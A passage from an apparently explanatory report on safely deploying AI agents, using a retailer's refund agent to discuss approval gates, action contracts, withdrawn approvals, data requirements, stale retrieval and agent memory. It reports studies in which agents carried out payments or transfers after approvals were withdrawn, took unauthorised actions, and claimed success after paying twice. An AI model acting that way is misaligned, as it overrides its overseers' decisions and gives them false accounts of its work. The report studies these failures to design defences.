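Bindschaedler and colleagues' design makes the approval part of the same transaction as the action. When the refund job starts, a program called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval rules and the current state of a ledger, a log that software can add to but not rewrite. The reviewer's evidence and decision go into that ledger. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential that can make a payment, so an agent that skips the gate has no way to pay. Before it pays, the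 adapter checks four conditions:

- the route that the job took passed through the right kind of approval;
- the decision belongs to the rules and ledger state that the manager fixed at the start;
- the payment is exactly the one in the decision, including any edits;
- if the decision reuses an earlier approval or comes from an automatic rule, it meets the tests set for that in advance.

A rejection then stops the payment even if a designer forgot to connect the "Reject" branch. But the design would not by itself fix the CrewAI fault, because it blocks unapproved payments without ensuring that approved ones go through. The four conditions also don't cover business facts that may change, such as whether someone has already refunded the order, so the retailer would have to add that check.

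The researchers tested the design only on generated plans and old records. The route checker made no mistakes on 999 synthetic plans, including some whose approval was missing, of the wrong kind or covered only some routes. The researchers also replayed 271,035 public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. Where the reviewed material had survived, the rebuilt version always matched the original. This supports using the ledger for audits, but nobody tried to get around the adapter or ran the design in a working company.

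The replay also showed a risk of automatic approval. One rule skipped review for short, apparently low-risk translations, but in about 63% of those cases the people who originally handled them had decided differently. The ledger made it possible to trace these disagreements to that rule.

### Limiting what the agent can request

A typed action contract is a precise description of one action that the agent may request, including the inputs it accepts and the checks it must pass. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built a system around such contracts for a customer-management application. The company's own software carries out each action, and the model can only fill in the fields. A contract for the retailer's refunds might look like this:

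| Part of the contract | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Order number, item, amount and reason, with no field for a card, so the money can only go back to the original one |
| Permission | The roles that may use the refund action |
| Validation | The amount can't exceed the item's price minus earlier refunds |
| Approval | A person approves €250 or more |
| Execution | The retailer's existing refund service, with all its usual checks |
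| Result | A payment reference, or an error that names the problem |

Sohail and Haider's system shows the model only the actions that the current user is allowed to take. If the model leaves out a required field, the software names the field so that the model can ask for it. If a search for "John" finds three clients, the software returns all three and changes nothing until someone chooses one. For sensitive jobs, a person sees the planned actions and can confirm them, remove one or cancel them all.

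With these protections on, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and made no harmful changes. With three of them off, it completed 17 tasks and made two harmful changes, adding a note to the wrong client's record and entering wrong data in another. The application's ordinary checks allowed both changes because the user had permission to make them and the data was in the right format. The protections also helped the model complete tasks, partly because specific error messages were easier to act on than "Failed to create client".

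The evidence is limited, though. Each task ran once per setting, in one application, with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than current ones. The researchers tested their own system and switched all three protections off together, so the test didn't measure each one's effect separately.

In the coffee machine case, a contract could catch a search that matches two orders. But if the agent has already chosen the March order and sends its number, every field in the request is valid. A reviewer is likely to notice the mistake only by comparing the request with the customer's message and delivery date, so the retailer needs both the contract and a good review screen.

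### Late answers, changed minds and who may approve

The system should never treat an unanswered request as approved, but it shouldn't treat it as refused either, because the customer may be owed the money. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires an action that is waiting for evidence to have a condition that reactivates it, a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. If a person has to approve an action again, their answer triggers a new check. The retailer could send an unanswered refund request to a second reviewer after four hours and cancel it after 24. The agent would then prepare a new request from current records. In the design described in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the software checks whether an approval has expired before using it, and each approval works only once.

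A reviewer may also approve only part of a request. If they reduce a refund to €500 because the customer is keeping the accessories, Bindschaedler and colleagues' ledger stores the original proposal, the change and the resulting refund, and the adapter can pay only that refund. When a request covers several items, the software has to track each one so that it completes the approved items and leaves the rejected ones alone. The models in Deng and colleagues' audit handled all 30 cases in which the person approved only some of the items.

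*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the effect of withdrawing an approval depends on how far the payment has gone. Withdrawing it can stop the payment request before the software sends it. After that, revoking the agent's permission blocks a retry but doesn't cancel the original request, so the retailer has to ask the payment service to stop it.

When a person withdraws an approval, the system also has to cancel the stored approval. In another of Deng and colleagues' tests, a person withdrew approval for one bank transfer and approved a different one in a message sent as the agent resumed. Agno made the first transfer before processing the message in all four cases with each model.

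Telling the agent that an approval may no longer hold reduces unauthorised actions, but not reliably enough. Santos-Grueiro tested each model on 18 tasks, with two different changes per task, such as a withdrawn approval or a change to a fact that the approval depended on. Each model did 36 runs without a notice of the change and 36 with one. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 runs through an unauthorised action without a notice, but only one with a notice. For Gemma, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 34 and 10. When the service itself checked the approval at the moment of acting, no unauthorised action went through. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval features of two popular frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, did not make this check. *Mandato* (2026) adds the useful precaution of refusing the action if the list of withdrawals is too old to trust.

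The retailer should also decide who may approve what. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each approval step specifies the authority a reviewer needs, and the record includes the reviewer's identity and credentials. The design allows only one decision-maker per step, so a rule that two people must approve very large refunds would need extra work. The agent must not have access to any account that can approve its requests. More people can be allowed to withdraw an approval than to give one. In *Mandato*, both the person who gave the authority and a supervisor can withdraw it, which would let a shift manager stop a payment after the reviewer has gone home.

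### Testing the same case both ways

A company can check its approval gate with the paired test that Deng and colleagues used. The retailer would copy the coffee-machine case into a test system, with the same orders, earlier refunds and proposed payment, and run it twice. The only difference between the runs would be that a person approves the payment in one and rejects it in the other.

| Decision | Payment record shows €600 paid once | Payment record shows no payment |
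|---|---|---|
| Approve | The gate works | The system has lost approved work |
| Reject | The system has ignored the rejection | The gate works |

The tester should read the payment and order records and disregard the agent's closing message, because agents in Li's experiment usually reported success even when they had paid or posted twice. The approved run should have exactly one payment, for the right order and to the right card. The rejected run should have no payment, including one that the system later reversed, and the order's status should not say "approved".

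One pair of ordinary runs would have missed most of the framework faults, so the retailer should repeat the test under the conditions that caused them. It could leave the request overnight while another branch of the workflow finishes, approve two refunds in one reply, withdraw an approval before the agent resumes, and make the payment system time out after it has paid. It should also have a shop assistant refund the machine by hand while the request is waiting. Neither run should then produce a second payment, even when the reviewer clicks "Approve".

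## Working out which data a use case needs

Even a working review gate can't stop a double refund if neither the agent nor the reviewer can see that a shop has already refunded the customer. The agent needs the record of that refund, not just more data in general. The retailer can identify which records are needed by starting from the decisions in the job.

### From decisions to data

The retailer should list every decision that the agent makes, including decisions not to act. The refund agent decides which order the customer means, whether anyone has already refunded the item, whether the policy covers the return, how much to pay, and whether to pass the case to an employee. For each decision, the retailer can then ask what a careful new employee would need to get it right:

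- facts about the case, such as the delivery date and any earlier refunds;
- rules, such as the returns policy and the limit on what the agent may pay;
- definitions, because a 14-day return period could start when the courier leaves the parcel with a neighbour or when the customer collects it;
- examples, such as photographs of courier damage alongside photographs of ordinary wear;
- permissions, meaning what the agent may read and do, and on whose behalf;
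- correct answers, meaning cases where someone competent has worked out the right decision, so that the retailer can test the agent;
- later outcomes, such as an appeal that succeeded or a returned box that turned out to be empty.

Past decisions are not always correct. If the log shows that an employee approved a return on day 20, the employee may have misread the policy or made an exception for a loyal customer. Later outcomes help distinguish these cases, but the record of them is incomplete. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, and many who are wrongly refused a refund give up without appealing. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a decision was right.

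Each data item also needs a maximum age. Suppose that on an average day, five of the 1,000 requests are for refunds that a shop has already made that day. If the agent works from last night's copy of the shop records, it can't see those refunds and could pay all five again. At the average request of €87, that would cost €435 a day. The same copy would be adequate for reporting last month's refunds.

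Finally, someone has to vouch for each item, and that person should be able to tell when it is wrong and get it corrected. The IT department can confirm that the delivery table is complete, but the manager who deals with the courier is more likely to know that some drivers mark parcels as delivered before they start their round.

If the retailer can't find a good source for something on the list, it can collect the data (for example, by asking customers for a photograph), send those cases to an employee, or leave that decision out of the agent's job. An easy way to check the list is to have an experienced employee work through some old cases using only the listed records. If the employee keeps wanting to look up something else, the list is incomplete.

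The table applies these questions to three jobs that the retailer might give an agent.

| What to ask about | Answering policy questions | Querying company figures | Paying refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decision | Which policy applies to this question | Which records count towards the figure | Whether to pay, how much and for which order |
| Facts | The customer's country and date of purchase, if the answer depends on them | Every sale and refund in the period | The order, payment, delivery record, photograph and earlier refunds |
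| Rules | The current policy, with its exceptions | How the finance team treats tax, currencies and cancelled orders | The returns policy, consumer law and payment limits |
| Definitions | "Unused", "faulty" | "Revenue", "active customer" | "Delivered", "damaged" |
| Examples | Past questions with good answers | The queries behind reports that people trust | Difficult cases, with the reasons for each decision |
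| Permissions | Which policies are for staff only | Which rows and columns the person asking may see | Which records the agent may read and how much it may pay |
| Correct answers | Answers that the policy's owner has checked | Queries that an analyst has written by hand, with their results | Cases that experienced staff have decided without seeing the agent's answer |
| Later outcomes | Complaints that an answer was wrong | Corrections to figures after publication | Appeals, warehouse inspections and payments that a bank reversed |
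| Maximum age | Updated before a new policy takes effect | Usually a day | Current at the moment of payment |
| Who vouches for it | The head of customer service | The finance team | The payments team for refunds, customer service for the policy |

### Why the same archive suits one use case and fails another

Suppose the retailer has a searchable archive of its policies, monthly reports and five years of emails with customers. The archive is good for answering policy questions, as long as the search leaves out policies that no longer apply. The agent usually only has to find the one passage that contains the answer.

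The archive is a bad source for company figures. If someone asks how many kettles the retailer refunded in November, the search might return the 20 passages that most resemble the question. If there were 340 refunds, the agent can't count them from 20 passages. The search could turn up a monthly report with a total, but that report might count refunds by purchase date when the person wanted payment date.

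For an agent that pays refunds, the archive provides the customer's account of what went wrong and plenty of good letters to imitate, but it doesn't show whether a shop refunded the item this morning.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) explains the difference with two questions. An agent can find the answer to "What is our company's return policy?" in a document. No document contains the answer to "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?", so the agent has to work out which customer "Acme Corp" is, check that the person asking may see that customer's orders, and choose the right database table. It then writes and runs a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and explains the result.

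Computing an answer requires more of the data than searching documents does. A document search can return passages about two customers called Acme and let the model tell them apart, but a query needs one customer number. Systems may also use different numbers for the same customer. If a query looks for a billing number in a table that uses service numbers, it may find nothing and report no error. A query that omits a necessary link between tables may return most of the right records, with no sign that the rest are missing.

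Permissions are also harder to apply when a question draws on several sources. A company can filter documents one at a time, but a question about customers with overdue invoices and open complaints may also need data from a source the person isn't allowed to see. Ahmed warns that quietly dropping the restricted data produces a plausible but misleading answer. The agent should refuse, ask the person to narrow the question, or explain that the answer is partial. That explanation needs careful wording, because "I couldn't retrieve the complaints" reveals that complaints exist.

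Ahmed also compared two designs on 21 questions about invented data. The simple design translated each question into a query and ran it. The second design checked permissions, identified the customer and declined questions that the data couldn't answer. The second design reached the right outcome 95% of the time, compared with 43% for the simple design, which broke the access rules seven times. On the questions that both designs answered, both were 90% accurate, so the whole improvement came from declining the right questions. Both designs received the same ready-made interpretation of each question. They also answered in less than half a millisecond, which is too fast for a large language model, so the test is about the checks around the model. It is still a good reason for the retailer to take permissions and customer numbers as seriously as the figures themselves.

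### Requirements that go missing

Most of what goes into the retailer's table has to come from people, who may not think to mention it. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the database company Oracle tested how well AI models draw this sort of information out of a customer. They started from a real four-month project in which one engineer delivered a system that turns questions from a cloud database service's users into SQL. From the project's records, they extracted 17 core requirements and six decisions the customer had left open.

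Eight of the 17 concerned data and evaluation. They included which data the engineer could train on, which was only for measuring results, and the fact that the customer's own questions came without correct queries to compare against. The other nine covered matters such as accuracy, speed and hardware.

Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and had all of this information. It opened with a short, more or less vague request, such as for something "accurate and responsive", and then answered the interviewing model's questions. The interviewer then submitted a list of requirements. Fifteen models each conducted 30 of these interviews.

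The models recovered 60.0% of the facts that the opening request had left out. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 81.7%, while the open-weight models, which anyone can download, recovered between 42% and 49%. The weaker models typically asked for clarification only two or three times. But asking more questions didn't always lead to better recovery. Opus 5.5 slightly outscored the earlier Opus 5 while averaging 5.5 rounds of questions instead of nine. A more detailed opening request didn't help much either, and recovery was highest when the customer began with the vaguest one.

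Some of the loss happened after the customer had answered. Of the 4,122 facts that the customer disclosed, 874 (21.2%) were missing from the final document or wrong in it. The customer has every reason to think that these points are settled. This kind of loss should be one of the easiest to prevent if the person who gave the answers checks the document against the conversation. Liu and colleagues recommend that people review the requirements before any building starts.

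A list of requirements can have a high recovery rate and still leave out something important. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the facts but left out the limits on response time, which the finished system had to meet. Similarly, if the retailer had 17 requirements and wrote down all of them except "shops also make refunds by hand", it would have recovered 94%, but its agent would still refund some customers twice.

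Recording open decisions is useful too. When GPT-5.6 Sol asked whether the system's queries had to be read-only, meaning unable to change the database, the customer replied that nobody had decided. The model recorded the question as unresolved instead of guessing. The retailer probably has similar questions, such as when the 14 days start if a neighbour takes the parcel, and an agent will decide them if no person does.

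The percentages are rough. They come from one project, in which a model with all the answers played the customer. Interviewing real people may well be harder, because they forget things and contradict their colleagues. Another model judged whether each fact was in the document, and a person who checked 51 of those judgements agreed with 70.6% of them.

### Good benchmark scores and bad queries

In the second half of the study, agents used the requirements to train and deliver their own system. The customer wanted at least 60% accuracy on the Spider benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, valid SQL for at least 90 of 100 questions from its own service, and an answer within 15 seconds in nine cases out of ten. Liu and colleagues ran four models in two set-ups each, and two of the eight runs met all three targets.

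The validity target caused the most failures. One of Grok 4.7's systems scored 75.8% on Spider, almost the best of the eight, and had by far the highest score on a second benchmark, BIRD, but failed on 13 of the customer's 100 questions. The system with the lowest Spider score, 55.9%, failed on only five.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the benchmarks and the customer's work in table structure, question style and SQL idioms. A system can perform well on the benchmark's tables and still write SQL that the customer's database rejects.

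Validity is also a low standard, because a query that adds up the wrong column is still valid. The study couldn't measure how often the systems answered the customer's 100 questions correctly, because the customer had no correct queries for them. This is like leaving the "correct answers" row of the retailer's table empty, and benchmark testing can't fill it in.

### When the data is scattered

Knowing which facts are necessary doesn't put them in one place. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six enterprises that were building data agents, in industries from healthcare to food services. They found four recurring problems:

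- The answer requires several databases, which may use different query languages.
- The same thing has different identifiers in different places, so that a book is "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another.
- The fact is buried in free text, such as a publication date in the middle of a product description.
- The question depends on specialist knowledge that isn't in the data. For example, anyone measuring how much a share price fluctuates has to use prices adjusted for share splits.

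The retailer's double payment could involve three of these. The shop and the website have separate databases, they number orders differently, and a shop assistant may have typed "refunded in full, box damaged" into a notes field instead of filling in the refund column.

Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark around the four problems. Companies wouldn't release their own data, so the researchers deliberately damaged public datasets, for example by moving values from columns into sentences. The current version has 104 questions across 17 datasets. A score is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly on the first attempt. The overall score gives every dataset equal weight, according to the *Data Agent Benchmark* page from UC Berkeley EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL.

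The best score depends on the version. On the original 54 questions, the top score in September 2026 was 94.67%, reported in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* by Torres and Mills (2026), who work for a company called permute.ai. Their entry ranked first of 40 when they submitted it. On the current 104 questions, Ma and colleagues report a best score of 57%, from GPT-5.5. Part of the gap comes from Torres and Mills using a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The larger set also seems harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% on a subset of 54 questions and 52% on all 104. The marking is fairly generous, because an answer that contains the correct result passes even if it also contains something false.

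When agents got a question wrong, they had usually chosen the right data. Ma and colleagues attributed 57% of the wrong answers to mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, 31% to a bad plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. In one case, an agent searched medical records for the word "MALE", which also matches "FEMALE", and mislabelled patients' sex. A language model classified the errors, and its labels fully matched a human checker's in only 20 of 30 cases, so the ranking of the causes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

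Brown (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, which tested 28 models on 201 real questions that employees of ClickHouse, a database company, had asked its internal agent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 76.6%. For every model that made a substantial number of errors, the most common failure was a wrong plan, which accounted for 53% to 82% of errors. ClickHouse had no checked answers, so it accepted an answer as correct if at least two of three models reached it independently. Brown acknowledges that nobody knows how often those models agreed on a wrong answer.

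Brown left out 232 of the 475 usable questions because they could not be answered from the 18 tables in the test. These tables were a reconstruction of ClickHouse's data warehouse, so employees may have been able to answer some of those questions from the real one. But a company that connected an agent to its main tables and announced that it was ready could find that people ask many questions the agent doesn't have the data to answer.

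### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI's internal data agent shows how much data a large company may have to supply. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that more than 3,500 employees use the company's data platform, which holds 70,000 datasets. Many tables look nearly the same. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how they differed, since some include logged-out users and others don't.

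An employee types a question in plain English, and the agent finds tables, writes SQL, checks the results and reports back. When Xu and colleagues described it in January, the agent ran on GPT-5.2 and used six layers of context.

| Layer | What it supplies | What the agent would otherwise lack |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, how tables feed into one another, and past queries | Which tables people normally combine |
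| Human annotations | Descriptions that experts have written | The business meaning of a column and its known traps |
| Code | An account of how a program builds each table, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes | What a table leaves out, such as all traffic from outside ChatGPT's own apps |
| Company documents | Material from Slack, Google Docs and Notion | Launches, faults, code names and official definitions of measures |
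| Memory | Corrections from earlier conversations | Odd details, such as the exact text that identifies one experiment |
| Live queries | The present contents and structure of a table | Anything that the stored descriptions omit or have wrong because they are old |

An agent can use the documents layer to explain why a correct query returns misleading numbers. In one case, someone asked why use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent replied that a logging fault had caused undercounting since 13 November. A description of the table's columns would not have revealed that. Without the documents, an agent might have reported the dip as a real fall in use, and a manager might have acted on it.

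Xu and colleagues illustrate memory with a question about how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator on each of the previous 30 days. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory of which tables to use, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds. This is one example that OpenAI chose, and it concerns speed, not accuracy, which could suffer if a note in memory is wrong and leads the agent to a wrong answer faster.

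To test accuracy, OpenAI keeps a set of questions about the measures it most cares about, each with a "golden" SQL query written by a person. The agent writes its own query, and software runs it and compares the result with the golden query's result. A model then grades the comparison, so that an extra column or a differently worded query doesn't count as a failure. OpenAI runs these tests continuously during development. Xu and colleagues don't say how often the agent passes, so outsiders can't tell how accurate it is.

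Permissions are the simplest part. The agent uses the access rights of whoever is asking, so it can't show anyone a table they couldn't already open. This wouldn't be enough for the refund agent, which has to read the retailer's payment records on behalf of a customer who has no right to read them. The retailer has to give the refund agent its own access rights and restrict each query to the customer's orders.

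Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the agent gave better results with fewer, more carefully chosen materials. Her team marks well-made dashboards and executive reports as sources of truth and gives little weight to casual queries. Tang described overconfidence as "a really big problem" because the agent would choose a table and start its analysis too soon. The team now instructs it to compare more tables before it begins.

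### Company-wide data first, or one use case first?

Companies disagree about how much of this work to do before they build an agent. Some want to clean, describe and connect the whole company's data first. Others prefer to choose one job and prepare only the data it needs.

Those who favour data first can point to the work that use cases share. Every agent at the retailer will need the shop's record for customer 8841 linked to the website's record for "m.keller", because they are the same person. If each team links these records separately, they will do it differently, and the finance agent's total may not match the refund agent's. Tang told VentureBeat that data governance is "not sexy" but important. She thinks a company's data has to be clean and well described, with a source of truth for the agent to consult.

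Some experimental evidence supports this. Torres and Mills's system learns in advance which columns play the same role in different datasets, such as "buyer_id" in one and "customer_id" in another. It then shows the agent only what is relevant to the question. This preparation raised the agent's score by 10.5 percentage points, from 84.13%. However, Torres and Mills have a commercial interest in the result and haven't released the code.

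Searching a large unprepared collection also goes badly. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes LakeQA, a test in which agents must find evidence among about 40 million documents and datasets and reason from it. None of seven leading models got more than 23% right, mainly because they failed to find the right datasets. The agents Ma and colleagues tested had only a handful of databases to look through for each question, so their apparently opposite finding doesn't contradict this one. Finding data is the bottleneck when an agent has to search everything. A company can avoid much of that difficulty by organising all its data or by giving the agent a narrower job.

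Ang and colleagues favour the narrower approach, or something close to it. They argue that no single way of organising data is correct, because the best structure depends on the task. A set of conversations might work best as a timeline for one agent and as a map of relationships for another. They propose that agents quickly build a structure for each task and revise it as results come in. In a test on long conversations between two people, an agent that used tables designed for the expected questions was about as accurate as a model that read the whole conversation, while using around a tenth as much text.

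General descriptions of data may also help the best models less than advocates expect. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, gave seven models a "semantic layer", a prepared guide to what each data source contains, how to read it and how it connects to the others. Across 1,514 tasks, the guide raised accuracy by 4.6 points for two weaker models that tended to give up. For the three strongest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy barely changed and the cost per task nearly doubled.

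The strong models sometimes stopped examining the data because they had the guide, and in those runs their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. The guide was rarely wrong. In an example from Sourati and colleagues, an agent reads in the guide that a sales table lists a price for each product. This is true, but the agent answers from that column and misses a second column with discounted prices, which it would have noticed if it had opened the table without the guide.

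That finding applies to describing data, which is only part of preparing it. A guide to where to find shop refunds doesn't help if the shop's computers never send them to head office. It also doesn't settle what "revenue" means when two departments disagree. Somebody has to fix these problems whatever model the company uses, and the benefit isn't limited to agents.

OpenAI already had a central data platform, and Tang said that the team then introduced the agent one department at a time, with context selected for each. A company without such a platform can copy the department-by-department rollout more easily than it can build the platform.

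None of these studies compared companies that prepared all their data first with companies that started from one use case, so which approach is cheaper or faster remains a matter of judgement. Starting with a use case seems the better default because it shows early whether the necessary data exists and gives the company a way to tell when the data is good enough. The main danger is that each agent ends up with its own slightly different copy of the customer list.

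The retailer can reduce that danger by fixing shared records at the source. The refund agent needs shop and website refunds in one up-to-date ledger, with one number for each order. The retailer should make this ledger a company record, with an owner in the payments team, because the finance agent will need it next. The photographs of damaged kettles can stay with the refund agent, and tidying five years of customer emails can wait until a decision depends on them.

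## Supplying data through instructions, retrieval and memory

The refund agent needs different kinds of data, such as a 14-day limit, a delivery record and a photograph of a cracked kettle. The retailer can supply it through instructions, retrieval, agent memory or fine-tuning. The method it chooses affects what happens when the data changes or turns out to be wrong.

### Choosing between the four

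| Question | Instructions | Retrieval | Agent memory | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly can the data change? | As soon as someone edits the text | As soon as the source changes | After every case, but old notes stay until someone deletes them | Only when the company trains the model again |
| Can the agent show its source? | Yes, if the company keeps each version | Yes, it can cite the document or record | Only if the note names the case it came from | No |
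| Can access differ by user? | Only if software assembles different instructions for each user | Yes, software can filter the results | Yes, if each note has its own access rule | No, everyone uses the same model |
| How can the company remove an error? | Edit one text | Correct the source and every copy | Delete the note and whatever the agent derived from it | Retrain, or go back to an earlier model |

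Fine-tuning does badly on all four questions, and poor examples can damage the model's behavior beyond the task being trained. It is best reserved for behavior that should stay the same, such as how a letter is formatted, and only if instructions don't work.

The choice between instructions and retrieval is closer. The agent always sees its instructions, so it can't fail to find them, but they take up space in its context in every case. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build customer-support agents from a company's documents and chats, then update them as policies changed. In their largest test, a simulated airline with over 10,000 documents, support agents that loaded prepared instructions by topic did about as well as the best agents that searched compiled notes. Agents that searched the raw documents through an ordinary index scored 13 percentage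 points lower.

Agents using the raw documents did worst on rules that had changed, scoring 11 to 13 points lower than on new rules. Agents using compiled material scored 3 to 7 points lower. Rewriting the notes removes the old rule, whereas a raw collection keeps both versions. The researchers ran each combination only once, and some of them work for Observe.AI, which sells customer-service software.

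In a smaller test by Devanathan and colleagues, the best agents had the common rules in their instructions and looked up only rare procedures, so 50% to 70% of requests needed no search. The retailer could sensibly do the same.

Memory is a poor place to store facts about orders. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' memory files on accounting problems omitted transactions, duplicated them and sometimes included invented ones. One file listed a sandwich payment that nobody had mentioned. The refund agent should therefore look up earlier refunds in the payment records every time.

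| Refund agent's data | How to supply it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Role, limits and escalation rules | Instructions, with the payment limits also in the payment software | They apply to every case |
| Main returns policy | Instructions, copied automatically from the owner's current version | Almost every case needs it |
| Rare rules, such as those for recalled products | Document retrieval | They would waste space in most cases |
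| Order, payment, delivery and earlier refunds | Live lookup for that order | They can change within minutes |
| Customer's message and photograph | Input with the request | They belong to one case |
| A customer's delivery habits | Memory, limited to that customer | They are useful later but private |
| Difficult past cases | Shared memory, after a person approves them | A wrong example could affect many customers |
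| Style of letters | Instructions with a few examples | Staff can change them easily |

### How retrieval finds the wrong version

Document search software often turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages closest to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from 30 days to 60, a question about it is almost equally close to both versions, so the similarity score doesn't show which one is in force.

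Duplicates make this worse. If the archive has four copies of the old page and one of the new, and the search returns three passages, the agent may see only old ones. With no conflicting passage to compare, it will report outdated information as fact, as *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) warns. Different documents can also contradict each other. *CLASH* (2026), a study of company policies, describes how updating one policy but not a related one can leave employees with incompatible instructions.

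Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance or rules had reversed. They gave models one outdated document and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without it. The document made a small Llama model abandon 30% of its correct answers and a small Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

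GPT-5.5, a stronger model, still abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. The refund agent is probably more vulnerable, because its training gave it no correct answer to compare with the old page and the retailer wants it to follow written policy.

Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and changed only the date of the question, so that the same document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. Models rarely changed their answers enough. But with a prompt that stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. These are older models, and newer ones may make better use of dates.

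Recent models still struggle with questions about conflicting records. In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,613 questions about simulated workplace records. Some records conflict, as when a team corrects a figure in a Slack message but an older page still shows the original. With ten retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 36.3% of questions about conflicts between sources and 67.5% of those that only required finding a stated fact. The weakest model correctly answered 11.8% of the conflict questions.

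Some of those failures happened during retrieval. Across the benchmark, a search that returned ten records found only 41% of the evidence needed, so the correction was often missing from what the model received. With 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these conflicts rose to 55.2%.

An agent given the right documents may still get a task wrong. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets 50 long tasks based on a payments company's work, with current and outdated guidance side by side. Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% correctly and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. Giving a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the applicable documents raised its score only from 43.3% to 50.0%, because it still had to interpret them and get the facts from the customer.

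Stronger models therefore handle conflicts better, but mainly when they see both versions with clear labels. In one test by Devanathan and colleagues, adding contradictory pages marked as drafts or archived did no harm, because the collection was small enough for the models to read it all. Labels worked less well when the current policy had a gap. After the researchers deleted the rule naming the team that handled one type of request, agents from six of the seven builder models failed every ticket of that type. They sent customers to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable.

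### The old 30-day page

Suppose the retailer cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 for orders placed from 1 October. Someone updates the main policy page, but an undated copy of the old version stays in the archive the agent searches. On 14 November, a customer asks to return an unused €320 coffee grinder, ordered after the change and delivered on 25 October.

1. The agent finds the right order and works out that the grinder arrived 20 days ago.
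2. It searches for the return period. The old page comes first, and the agent reads "within 30 days of delivery".
3. Since 20 is less than 30, it proposes a full refund.
4. The automatic checks pass. The amount matches the price, the money is going to the original card, and nobody has refunded the order.
5. The refund is above €250, so it goes to a reviewer, whose screen shows the delivery date and the clause that the agent found.
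6. The reviewer compares 20 days with 30 and approves.
7. The payment system sends €320 that the retailer didn't owe.

The reviewer read everything on the screen and reasoned correctly. The delivery record and the clause are both genuine, but the clause no longer applies. A reviewer who remembers the change could still object, but would have to trust their memory over a written policy. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the dermatologists usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one.

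A second model can make the same mistake. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The models could read both the old and the new text. Of 24 answers that cited a replaced standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the texts alone, but only one when it also had an incomplete register that listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to nine. Warning these two models that the register was incomplete restored most of the catches but also brought back false alarms.

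The cost depends on how often the search ranks the old page first. If 20 of the 1,000 daily requests are returns between day 15 and day 30, and the old page comes first for six of them, the retailer wrongly pays about €522 a day, at an average of €87 per request. A daily random sample of 50 requests would include one of these errors about every three days.

To prevent this, the review screen should take the policy from its owner's current version, regardless of which passage the agent found. It could show "Return period for this order: 14 days. Delivered 20 days ago." Software could compare those two numbers on every request, with an exception for faulty goods, and block late refunds that are too small to go to a reviewer.

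### How memory repeats a mistake

After refunding the grinder, the agent might save a note: "Unused item, day 20, full refund, approved by reviewer." A week later, someone deletes the old page. Another customer then asks to return an unused toaster on day 19. The agent retrieves the grinder note because the case is similar, and issues another refund. Deleting the page didn't prevent the error because the agent still had the note, which also records a reviewer's approval.

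*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying tendency "experience-following". When a new task closely resembles a saved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the saved output too. This is useful if the saved case was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may copy the error and save the result as another example.

The study tested three agents: one that answered questions about patient records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Each started with 100 to 180 saved cases and then followed different rules about what to add. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

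| What the agent saved | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with unhelpful cases deleted | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

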